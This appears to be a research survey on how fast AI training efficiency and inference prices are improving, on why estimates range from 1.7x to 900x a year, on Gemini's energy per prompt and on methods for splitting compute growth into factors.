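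Here k is the benefit from more compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. To estimate k, they used families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model and see how fast it rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta b / k}$$

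The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

The range is 1 to 50x, mostly because k is so uncertain. Only three model families had enough data, all of them from Meta's Llama series, with four models each:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
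|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x | 2–10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1–10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7–50x |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to exclude it. The central estimate rises from 6x to 9x if the trend follows the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones. This may be partly because a very capable model can owe its score to a huge amount of compute while using fairly ordinary methods.

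### Catching up with the frontier

Estimates are much higher when they measure how fast the compute needed to train a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

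The team set a series of score levels on Artificial Analysis's index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each level, it found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute. Each level gives its own rate of decline:

| Score level | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year |
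|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 11x |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6x |
| 25 | 7 | 210x |
| 30 | 5 | 17x |
| 35 | 5 | 26x |
| 40 | 6 | 16x |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1x |

The median over all the levels, including four not in this table, is 16x. The 60x is rounded from 57x, which comes from a weighted average of the logarithms. It depends heavily on the level at 45 points, without which it would be about 25x. The line for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its score, not because training methods improved tenfold in a week.

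In the comments on the full post, a critic argued that the whole result depended on a few inefficient models like Grok 3. The author repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, and got a median of 16x and an average of 44x. The critic conceded that this claim was wrong but still considered the method unreliable. The author's best guess is 20x, which is lower than the headline figure, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

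Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba give some support to the high rates. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and used about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40x reduction per year. The newer model costs more to run because it reasons at length before it answers, but the two were also very close when tested without the extra training for reasoning.

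Mertens and colleagues found similar rates of catch-up with a different benchmark. They looked for the smallest models that reached a low score, which a model first passed in January 2023. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold by early 2025, or at least 6x a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or close to 60x a year. The choice of which developers to include could therefore account for the whole difference between the lower and higher rates.

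This sensitivity comes partly from choosing the model that used the least training compute at each date. Mertens and colleagues found that, even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. When models differ this much, the lowest compute on record tends to fall as more models come out, even if the typical model doesn't improve. Errors in the compute estimates have the same effect, because a model whose compute is underestimated is more likely to set a record.

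There are also real reasons why catching up is easier than moving the frontier. Suppose a company trains the world's best model with 10^26 FLOP (all figures here are invented). A year later, a competitor trains on that model's answers and matches it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so catch-up progress is 20x. Meanwhile, the first company uses another 10^26 FLOP with better methods and gets a model that would have taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier, so frontier progress is 4x. The first company had no better model to copy. The competitor also knew from the start that its goal was achievable, and it may have read about some of the methods.

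A forecast of how good the best models will become should multiply growth in physical compute by the rate of efficiency improvement at the frontier. Multiplying 5x by 60x would give growth of 300x a year in effective compute, but most of that growth would come from reproducing existing abilities with less compute.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
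|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49–1.65x |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | Not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8–6.3x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5x | Not given |
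| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the frontier of capability | 6x | 1–50x |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x or 57x | 2–30,000x across score levels |

The ranges aren't comparable. Patel and Han's is narrow because it covers only the noise in their experiment, not the uncertainty about whether results from small models hold for large ones.

Gains that grow with scale explain some of the differences. If the saving from a better design grows as a power s of compute, then growth of g times a year in compute makes measured efficiency grow by

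$$g_A = g^{\,s}$$

even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of modern Transformers rises 63% a year if compute grows at its historical 4.1x. This implies that s is about 0.35. But measured against ordinary Transformers, the same models have a constant advantage of 2x from using mixtures of experts, so their efficiency doesn't grow at all. A high rate of past progress against an old design therefore doesn't mean that today's developers can expect similar gains over what they already have.

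Scale-dependent gains also complicate the formula for effective compute. Suppose measured efficiency rises 3x a year while compute grows 5x. If s is 0.35, compute growth accounts for 5^0.35, or about 1.75x, of the efficiency gain, and new ideas account for the remaining 1.7x. If compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow 1.7x a year, not 3x. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a more optimistic possibility. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic labs already do.

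The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate because compute has grown while algorithms have improved. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the growth in frontier capability as 0.55 units a year. If capability rises by k units for each unit increase in the natural log of compute, 5x annual growth in compute adds k × ln 5, or 1.61k, and the rest has to come from algorithms. If k is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.32 units and leaves 0.23, which is an efficiency gain of 3x a year. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for 0.19 and leaves 0.36, which is a gain of 20x a year. The same rise in capability is consistent with both. Deciding between them would require models from the same date and recipe trained with very different amounts of compute, which developers rarely publish at large scale.

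The gain that remains after subtracting compute comes from better data as well as better algorithms. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents Beren Millidge's argument that calling this gain "algorithmic progress" is therefore misleading. Patel and Han's experiment supports him, at least for small models. Epoch AI adds that the estimated gains are hard to believe if they come from algorithms alone. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs aren't different enough to explain that.

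Distillation and synthetic data can produce especially large apparent savings, because analysts usually leave out the compute for the larger model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its parent model's performance with 3% of the training compute, a saving of more than 30x. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft uses compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft's result may owe a lot to its Phi models, which it trained largely on synthetic text. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their 2025 analysis, but developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled. MIRI deliberately kept them in, which is reasonable for measuring how capabilities spread, since developers do learn from existing models.

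Developers also train their models for the tests that people watch, so efficiency can rise faster on those tests than in general. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score that models reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. The study used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, fitting this limit to earlier generations and checking it against later ones. The limit hardly moved on four of six benchmarks but kept rising in mathematics. Mertens and colleagues also found faster progress in mathematics, 11x instead of 7.5x over the same period. Developers have worked hard on mathematics, so this could be a real improvement, preparation for the tests, or both.

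The stable limit on the other four benchmarks is hard to reconcile with rapid gains in efficiency. Typical models may have improved while the best ones were already close to what their compute allowed. A benchmark also can't show much further progress once most good models score near the maximum.

Most of the compute estimates leave out post-training, while the benchmark scores include its benefits, such as the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning training. Part of that gain shifts compute from training to use, because reasoning models need more compute to answer each question. There isn't enough public data on post-training compute to estimate its yearly trend.

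After reviewing this evidence, Ho guesses that efficiency rises about 10x a year if one counts all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He says his guess might change from day to day. The evidence seems strong enough to show that efficiency is improving, but not to determine whether the rate is closer to 3x or 10x a year.

### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Laws state compute thresholds as fixed numbers of FLOP, while the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. If efficiency rises by a factor g per year, the time until the requirement has fallen by a factor R is

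$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

If a capability takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, which is the EU's threshold, and that requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will reach 10^24 FLOP in ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, it will take about 1.3 years.

| Gain per year | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 3.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 |
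| 3x | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16x | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60x | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The relevant rate here is the rate of catch-up, because a regulator wants to know whether anyone can train such a model by any means, including copying a better one. The EU's counting rules even exclude the compute used to train the model being copied.

But extending the highest rates for long would be a mistake. After three years at 60x a year, a single H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak could train the model in less than a day and a half. The decline should also slow as the requirement falls, because many improvements do little for small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues think that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved by only about 20x in a decade, less than hardware did.

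According to *The Closing Window* (2026), as dangerous models need less compute to train, governments that want to control them by monitoring compute would have to keep lowering the threshold for the clusters they monitor, and developers could eventually train such models on clusters too small to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were enough, this kind of control would probably become impossible.

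Even a compute threshold that keeps pace with average efficiency would be inaccurate, because models trained with the same compute differ so much in capability. A model in the most efficient tenth of its developer's models can outperform one in the least efficient tenth that used 41 times as much compute. Lowering the EU's threshold to 10^24 FLOP would therefore cover some weak models and still miss some stronger ones.

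## Measuring the falling cost of using a given capability

The cost of using a given capability, which matters more to customers than training efficiency does, has also been falling. Published estimates of the fall range from 1.7x to 900x a year because they are based on the prices of different things over different periods.

### Building the price series

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a model's cost at a fixed score as the minimum spending needed for the model to reach that score. If no amount of spending is enough, the cost has no finite value.

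To turn this into a price series, an analyst chooses a benchmark and a score, goes through the models in order of release, and keeps each one that reaches the score at a lower price than all earlier ones. The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price p over time t, in years:

$$\ln p = a - rt$$

The price then falls by a factor of e^r each year.

Epoch AI applied this method in 2025 to prices per million tokens, averaged over three input tokens for every output token. One of its series starts with GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. These models successively offered at least that score for less:

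| Date of price | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

A line fitted to these six points gives r = 3.75, a fall of about 43x a year, and Epoch AI reports 40x. Comparing only the first and last prices gives 27x a year. The price fell unevenly, dropping 46-fold between late February and May 2024 and then hardly moving for seven months.

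The rate depends heavily on the score that the analyst chooses. Epoch AI used six benchmarks and several scores on each, and found falls of 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. In the table below, the yearly rates follow from its fitted lines:

| Score to reach | First and last price | Length of series | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% on HumanEval (programming) | $3.25 to $0.12 | 18 months | 9x |
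| 86% on MMLU (general knowledge) | $37.50 to $0.18 | 23 months | 16x |
| 33% on GPQA Diamond | $37.50 to $0.12 | 21 months | 40x |
| 50% on GPQA Diamond | $15.00 to $0.12 | 13 months | 46x |
| 53% on GPQA Diamond | $7.50 to $0.12 | 7 months | 900x |

Raising the required score on GPQA Diamond from 50% to 53% increases the estimated rate of cost decline almost twentyfold, to 900x. That change in the threshold is about as large as the average gap between two organisations' scores for the same models on this benchmark (2.9 percentage points). The 900x rate also depends on Phi 4, which scored exactly 53%. If it had scored one point lower, two later models would have replaced it in the series, and the rate would have been about 150x.

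The 900-fold annual decline is extrapolated by regression from the fastest series, in which the price fell 62-fold in seven months. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year. It took this as a sign that price declines had accelerated, but was less sure that the fastest ones would persist. An earlier analysis by the investment firm a16z had found a decline of about 10x a year, using two scores on MMLU.

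Models with the same benchmark score may also differ in capability, because developers train their models for popular tests. A cheap model can match an expensive one on a benchmark without being as useful.

### Price per token and price per task

Customers pay for tokens but want finished tasks. If a task uses n tokens of each type at a price p, and a share s of attempts succeed, the average cost of a finished task is

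$$\text{cost per finished task} = \frac{n_{\text{input}}\,p_{\text{input}} + n_{\text{cached}}\,p_{\text{cached}} + n_{\text{output}}\,p_{\text{output}}}{s}$$

Suppose the average price falls tenfold in a year, from $10 to $1 per million tokens, while tokens per attempt rise fivefold, from 200,000 to 1 million (invented figures):

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10.00 | $1.00 | 10x cheaper |
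| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 5x more |
| Cost per attempt | $2.00 | $1.00 | 2x cheaper |
| Attempts that succeed | 60% | 90% | 1.5x more |
| Cost per finished task | $3.33 | $1.11 | 3x cheaper |

The customer's cost fell threefold, although the token price fell tenfold. If the token price had fallen only fourfold, each attempt would have cost 25% more than before.

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 price series because they use many more tokens than other models. For the other models, it found that the cost of running a benchmark had fallen about as fast as the price per token. The largest difference between the two rates was 200x versus 400x a year.

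Token prices can also understate the fall in the cost of a task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To score about 27%, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. The total cost fell roughly threefold, even though these figures imply that the price per output token almost tripled.

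The usual average of three input tokens to one output token also suits agents badly. In coding runs priced at the list prices of Kimi K3, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found this breakdown when the model used little reasoning:

| | Share of tokens | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

These shares imply that, compared with a new input token, a cached token costs a tenth as much and an output token costs five times as much. The standard average is therefore about six times what this agent paid per token. It also leaves out the price of cached input, although halving that price would have cut the agent's bill by 13%.

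### How fast the cost of a task has fallen

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) priced whole benchmark runs. They took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI's test records and multiplied it by the lowest price per token they found in archived web pages. For GPQA Diamond, this gave 138 prices for 93 models between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted the price of a run against the model's score and the date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

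The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. With all models included, the fall was almost half as large. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are much lower than Epoch AI's. They counted the extra tokens that newer models use, left out the first years of the market, and had nearly ten times as many models for each benchmark. The rate still varied greatly with the chosen score, from 1.7x a year in the lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores to 31x in the highest.

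Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year as the models grew larger and reasoned for longer, even though matching the previous year's capability became much cheaper. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Rising costs accounted for much less of the progress in mathematics and programming.

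Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also found that progress didn't depend on higher spending. When it capped AI spending at between 1/4 and 1/32 of what a person would cost for the same task, the length of the tasks that models could complete grew just as fast. One reason is that the long tasks models complete tend to be cheap, so the result may not hold for the long tasks they still fail.

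In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance had fallen 13x a year since 2023. The estimate uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit that reaches that level.

All these estimates follow the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead estimated how prices moved across the whole market. Zhu combined the scores from many benchmarks into one capability θ for each model and fitted

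$$\ln p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t$$

Here p is a model's list price per token, β is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and δ is the price level in month t for constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, δ fell by 0.51 a year, which is a price fall of 40%, or 1.7x, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Following the price of each existing model, as the US consumer price index does for software, shows a fall of only 7% a year, because developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price.

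The fall is much slower than 5x to 10x partly because extra capability adds little to a model's price. In Zhu's main estimate, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost about 75% more. Average capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in the eighteen months while the average list price hardly changed. At that premium, this amounts to a modest price cut. A customer with one difficult task that only an expensive model could do at first may have seen a far larger cut.

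Zhu's result is also sensitive to the capability scale. Removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it cut Zhu's fastest estimate of the price decline from 2.4x a year to 1.5x. A price index depends on how far apart models are in capability, which a ranking doesn't show.

The time window matters as well. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall at all. For the price of a completed task, even the direction changes with the window and method:

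| Series, ending July 2026 | Change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| From September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| From March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

All three intervals include zero, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the first version of the paper. The data were too weak because they contained only one measurement of each model's token use, from summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. They also included only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13x figure, so they neither confirm nor contradict it.

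*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) divides the market by product tier instead. It found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models, a 1.9x fall per year, and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Flagship prices showed almost no trend because they were kept high by reasoning models, which cost 31.5 times as much per token as other models on average.

| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year |
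|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 9–900x, median 50x |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance | 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5–10x |
| Du | Tokens from economy models, whatever their capability | 1.9x |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market, at constant capability | 1.7x |

The rates for fixed performance are the right ones for forecasting when AI will become cheap enough for a particular job, and 5x to 13x is better supported than 50x. Economists who want to adjust total AI spending for quality need something closer to Zhu's index.

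### Why price isn't cost

The price of a token depends on more than the efficiency of the chips and software:

$$\text{price per token} = \frac{\text{cost of a chip-hour}}{\text{tokens per chip-hour}} \times \text{markup}$$

The markup can fall without technical progress. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that prices fell less for openly licensed models than for the market as a whole. It suggests cheap open models may have forced developers of closed models to charge less for new ones around May 2024. Epoch AI thinks shrinking margins could explain some of the fall in prices but found no clear evidence that they did.

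A markup can also be below one. A company that wants more users may sell tokens at a loss or include them in a cheap subscription. When it stops doing so, the price rises even though serving costs haven't risen.

Some customers also pay less than the list price, because developers offer discounts for cached input, large commitments and batches of work that can wait. Zhu notes that if these discounts grew, actual prices fell faster than list prices, but there is no public record of whether they did. One model in Zhu's data had three prices at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, one from a price-comparison site and one from resellers.

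To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to serve these models, so margins should be thin. They then divided the yearly fall in price by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3x a year, which left about 3x a year from better models and software. For GPQA Diamond, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives 3.22x, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x.

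The answer depends on how quickly hardware performance per dollar improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023. Using that rate instead of 1.3x would lower the 3.22x to about 2.8x. However, chip prices also include profit margins. Nvidia's are relatively high, so some companies' custom chips offer more performance per dollar.

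Token prices understate technical progress when a chip shortage raises rents, and overstate it when a glut lowers them. In 2026, GPU rental prices rose even as serving software improved. Suppose, for illustration, that rent rises from $2.00 to $2.60 per chip-hour while better software doubles the tokens produced per chip-hour. The cost per token falls by a factor of 2 / 1.3 = 1.54. An analyst who assumes that hardware became 1.3x cheaper, in line with the long-term trend, would credit software with only a 1.54 / 1.3 = 1.18x improvement instead of 2x.

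### Energy and cost measured by the operator

An operator can measure what serving its models takes, without markups. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, did this for Google's Gemini app. They recorded the power that its machines drew and divided the energy by the number of prompts. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours:

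| Part of the system | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and their memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for peaks or failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |

Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, as a typical benchmark would, gives 0.10. The figure excludes training and the user's own device.

A year earlier, the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy, or about 8 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier, which together account for nearly all of the fall. The model improvements include mixtures of experts and distillation. The share of hardware-manufacturing emissions that Google assigns to each prompt fell 36-fold, which suggests that machine time per prompt fell about as much as energy. The cost of serving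 a median prompt therefore probably fell by a similar factor.

This series doesn't hold capability fixed, because both the models and the questions people asked them changed over the year. Elsworth and colleagues also calculate the median in an unusual way. They rank the models by average energy per prompt, find the model that serves the middle prompt in that ranking, and report that model's average.

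With this method, a small shift of prompts between models can produce a very large fall in the reported median. Suppose a large model uses 8 watt-hours per prompt and serves 55% of prompts, while a small one uses 0.3 and serves the other 45% (invented figures). The median is 8 watt-hours. If 10% of all prompts then move to the small model, the median falls 27-fold to 0.3, while the mean falls only 17%, from 4.5 to 3.8. Google hasn't published the breakdown that would show whether such a shift contributed to the 33x fall.

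Heavy use also barely changes a median. If a tenth of prompts started long tasks that each used a hundred times as much energy as before, total consumption could rise about tenfold while the median stayed the same. Multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts therefore doesn't give Gemini's total energy use, even for text.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, either because they are very long or because they go to models that run on mostly idle machines. These outliers vary a lot over time, so a mean would poorly represent a typical user's prompt. The median suits someone who wants to know how much energy an ordinary question uses, but planning power supplies or estimating a company's costs requires the mean. Google could have published both.

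Google has also stated that it cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025, a factor of 4.5. This is closer to what an investor wants to know than energy per prompt, but its meaning depends on the unit. If the unit is a token, and the average request used twice as many tokens by the end of the year, the cost of a request fell by a factor of only 2.3. The 4.5x also can't be compared directly with the 33x, which covers the year to May 2025 and only the median text prompt.

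## Splitting growth into its parts

Many AI indicators are products of other quantities. A developer's computing power is the electrical power it has times the computing power it gets per watt, and the computing power sold in a quarter is the number of chips sold times their average speed. Splitting growth into such factors shows what might slow it down. For example, more electrical power requires grid connections and generators, while more computing power per watt requires new chips.

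### Growth rates that add up

Percentages are awkward for this purpose because they don't add. If one factor grows 50% and another 100%, their product grows 200%. Logarithms do add. If an indicator is the product of n factors that grow by g₁ to gₙ, its own growth G satisfies

$$\ln G = \ln g_1 + \ln g_2 + \dots + \ln g_n, \qquad \text{share of factor } i = \frac{\ln g_i}{\ln G}$$

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100e to 1,743,000. Its electrical power grew 9.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Compute per watt therefore grew about 1.8-fold, from 515 to 917 H100e per megawatt.

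| Period | Computing power | Electrical power | Compute per watt | Share due to electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7x | 3.0x | 1.25x | 83% |
| 2025 | 4.5x | 3.2x | 1.43x | 76% |
| Both years | 16.9x | 9.5x | 1.78x | 80% |

Nobody measured OpenAI's compute per watt. Epoch AI calculated the H100e from the power figures and an assumed mix of chips, so the 1.8x mostly reflects the assumed mix. Electrical power accounts for most of the growth under any mix, from 77% if all the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Blackwells to 90% if they were all Hoppers.

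The 1.8x works out to 1.33x a year. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34x a year. Their study covers earlier years and uses 16-bit speeds, but it suggests that the assumed chip mix is at least reasonable.

### Shares of an absolute change

Dividing the additional H100e between the two factors is harder. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e. Average computing power per chip therefore rose about 21%, from 2.06 to 2.5 H100e. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in the number of chips accounts for 72% of the growth.

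How much of the additional 1 million H100e came from shipping more chips depends on the order of the calculation. At the old average speed, the 315,000 extra chips provide 650,000 H100e, leaving 350,000 for higher speed. An analyst could equally well start with speed. Raising the speed of the original 485,000 chips adds 212,000 H100e, leaving 788,000 for the extra chips. The two answers differ by 138,000 H100e, the amount added because the extra chips were also faster.

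A standard remedy is to average the results from every possible order. With two factors, this average is the midpoint between the two results. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) shows that the average follows from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it.

Another remedy, the logarithmic-mean method, divides the absolute change in proportion to the logarithms:

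$$\text{contribution of factor } i = \frac{Q_1 - Q_0}{\ln Q_1 - \ln Q_0} \times \ln g_i$$

Q₀ and Q₁ are the indicator's values at the start and end. For Broadcom, the fraction is 1,000,000 / 0.693, or about 1.44 million. Multiplying it by ln 1.65 gives 722,000 H100e from more chips, and multiplying it by ln 1.21 gives about 278,000 from higher speed.

| Method | Broadcom: share due to more chips | OpenAI: share due to more electrical power |
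|---|---|---|
| Change the quantity first | 65% | 53% |
| Change speed or efficiency first | 79% | 95% |
| Shapley average | 72% | 74% |
| Logarithmic mean | 72% | 80% |

For OpenAI, the order matters a lot because both factors grew so much. Depending on the order, an analyst could attribute barely half or nearly all of the added compute to power without making an arithmetic error.

The logarithmic mean is usually the more convenient remedy, since it gives the same shares as the split of the growth rate. Researchers often use it to study energy and emissions, as in *A Logarithmic Mean Divisia Index Decomposition of CO2 Emissions from Energy Use* (2024). *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) demonstrates for bank loans that the contributions can also be added across items and periods, so an analyst could calculate them for each chip model and sum them.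 The method fails for a chip with no sales in the first period, because zero has no logarithm, but the Shapley average still works in that case.

Neither method can give a precise split if the inputs are too rough. If Broadcom's "doubling" was anywhere from 1.9x to 2.1x, higher speed could account for 22% to 33% of the growth.

### The leftover

In both of these examples, one factor is simply the total divided by the other, so nothing can be left over. When the factors come from separate sources, their product seldom matches the observed growth exactly. The leftover is the ratio of the two:

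$$\text{leftover} = \frac{G}{g_1 \times g_2 \times \dots \times g_n}$$

Heffernan reports that Epoch AI split the growth in training compute for frontier models since 2018 into more chips (1.7x a year), longer training runs (1.5x) and faster chips (1.4x). Together these give growth of 3.6x a year, but training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020. The remaining factor of 1.4x is as large as the contribution from faster chips. Rounding could explain part of it, since the unrounded product could be as high as 3.9x. The two growth rates also cover different periods, and developers may have gained speed from lower-precision arithmetic, which the figure for chips doesn't include.

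Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in chip performance per dollar, which together nearly match the total. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year, so 5x annual growth in compute implies 1.43x more compute per dollar each year. This is close to its separate estimate that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year. This split is more useful for estimating when the money might run out, but it doesn't show how much of the growth came from longer training runs, which can't keep lengthening forever.

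Epoch AI reports that capital spending by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, grew 70% in 2025, and that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two gives expected growth of 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2x in new compute from the world's chip purchases. The observed growth was 2.7x, which leaves a factor of 1.22 unexplained, or 20% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

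This leftover must come from better performance per dollar, which Epoch AI finds was 91% higher for chips bought in 2025 than for those bought in 2024. Spending by other companies does not explain it. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for chip spending add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. That is growth of 1.63x, slightly less than the hyperscalers' 1.7x, although the chip figures are adjusted for inflation.

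That gain is actually too large, because 1.63 × 1.91 gives 3.1x. The difference seems to come from the unit. Epoch AI's price data use total processing performance, while H100e counts only 8-bit operations. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the choice rarely matters. The GB300 is an exception, with 1.5 times the GB200's speed at 4 bits but about the same speed at 8. Recalculating the totals with the GB300 at two thirds of its rating gives the observed 2.7x:

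| Calculation for 2025 | Spending | Performance per dollar | New compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' spending and the long-term trend | 1.70x | 1.30x | 2.2x |
| Chip spending, total processing performance | 1.63x | 1.91x | 3.1x |
| Chip spending, GB300 counted at 8 bits | 1.63x | 1.68x | 2.7x |

The match shows that the original prediction failed mainly because it used an average rate of improvement for an exceptional year. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then rose quickly as buyers switched to Blackwell. In a year between chip generations, the same formula would probably predict too much growth. The match doesn't confirm the 2.7x, since both calculations use Epoch AI's sales estimates.

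A small part of the gain in performance per dollar came from lower spending on the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, rather than from better technology. The H20 fell from 10% of chip spending in 2024 to 3% in 2025. Leaving it out of both years lowers the gain from 1.91x to 1.82x.

### Splitting token volume

The natural split for use is

$$\text{tokens} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{tasks}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{task}}$$

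Companies regularly publish user numbers, but none of the large ones seems to publish tasks per user or tokens per task. Requests are the nearest substitute for tasks. Google's figures for the Gemini app imply that users grew about 2.25x in a year and requests per user about 3.1x. Tokens per request remain unknown without a token count for the app. Google's total token count can't be used instead because it includes search summaries and customers' programs.

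Counting requests is also becoming a less accurate way to count tasks. A question to a chatbot is usually one request, while a task for an agent can take 20 to 100 turns, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. When an agent makes more requests to finish the same job, a split that counts requests as tasks wrongly shows each user doing more tasks.

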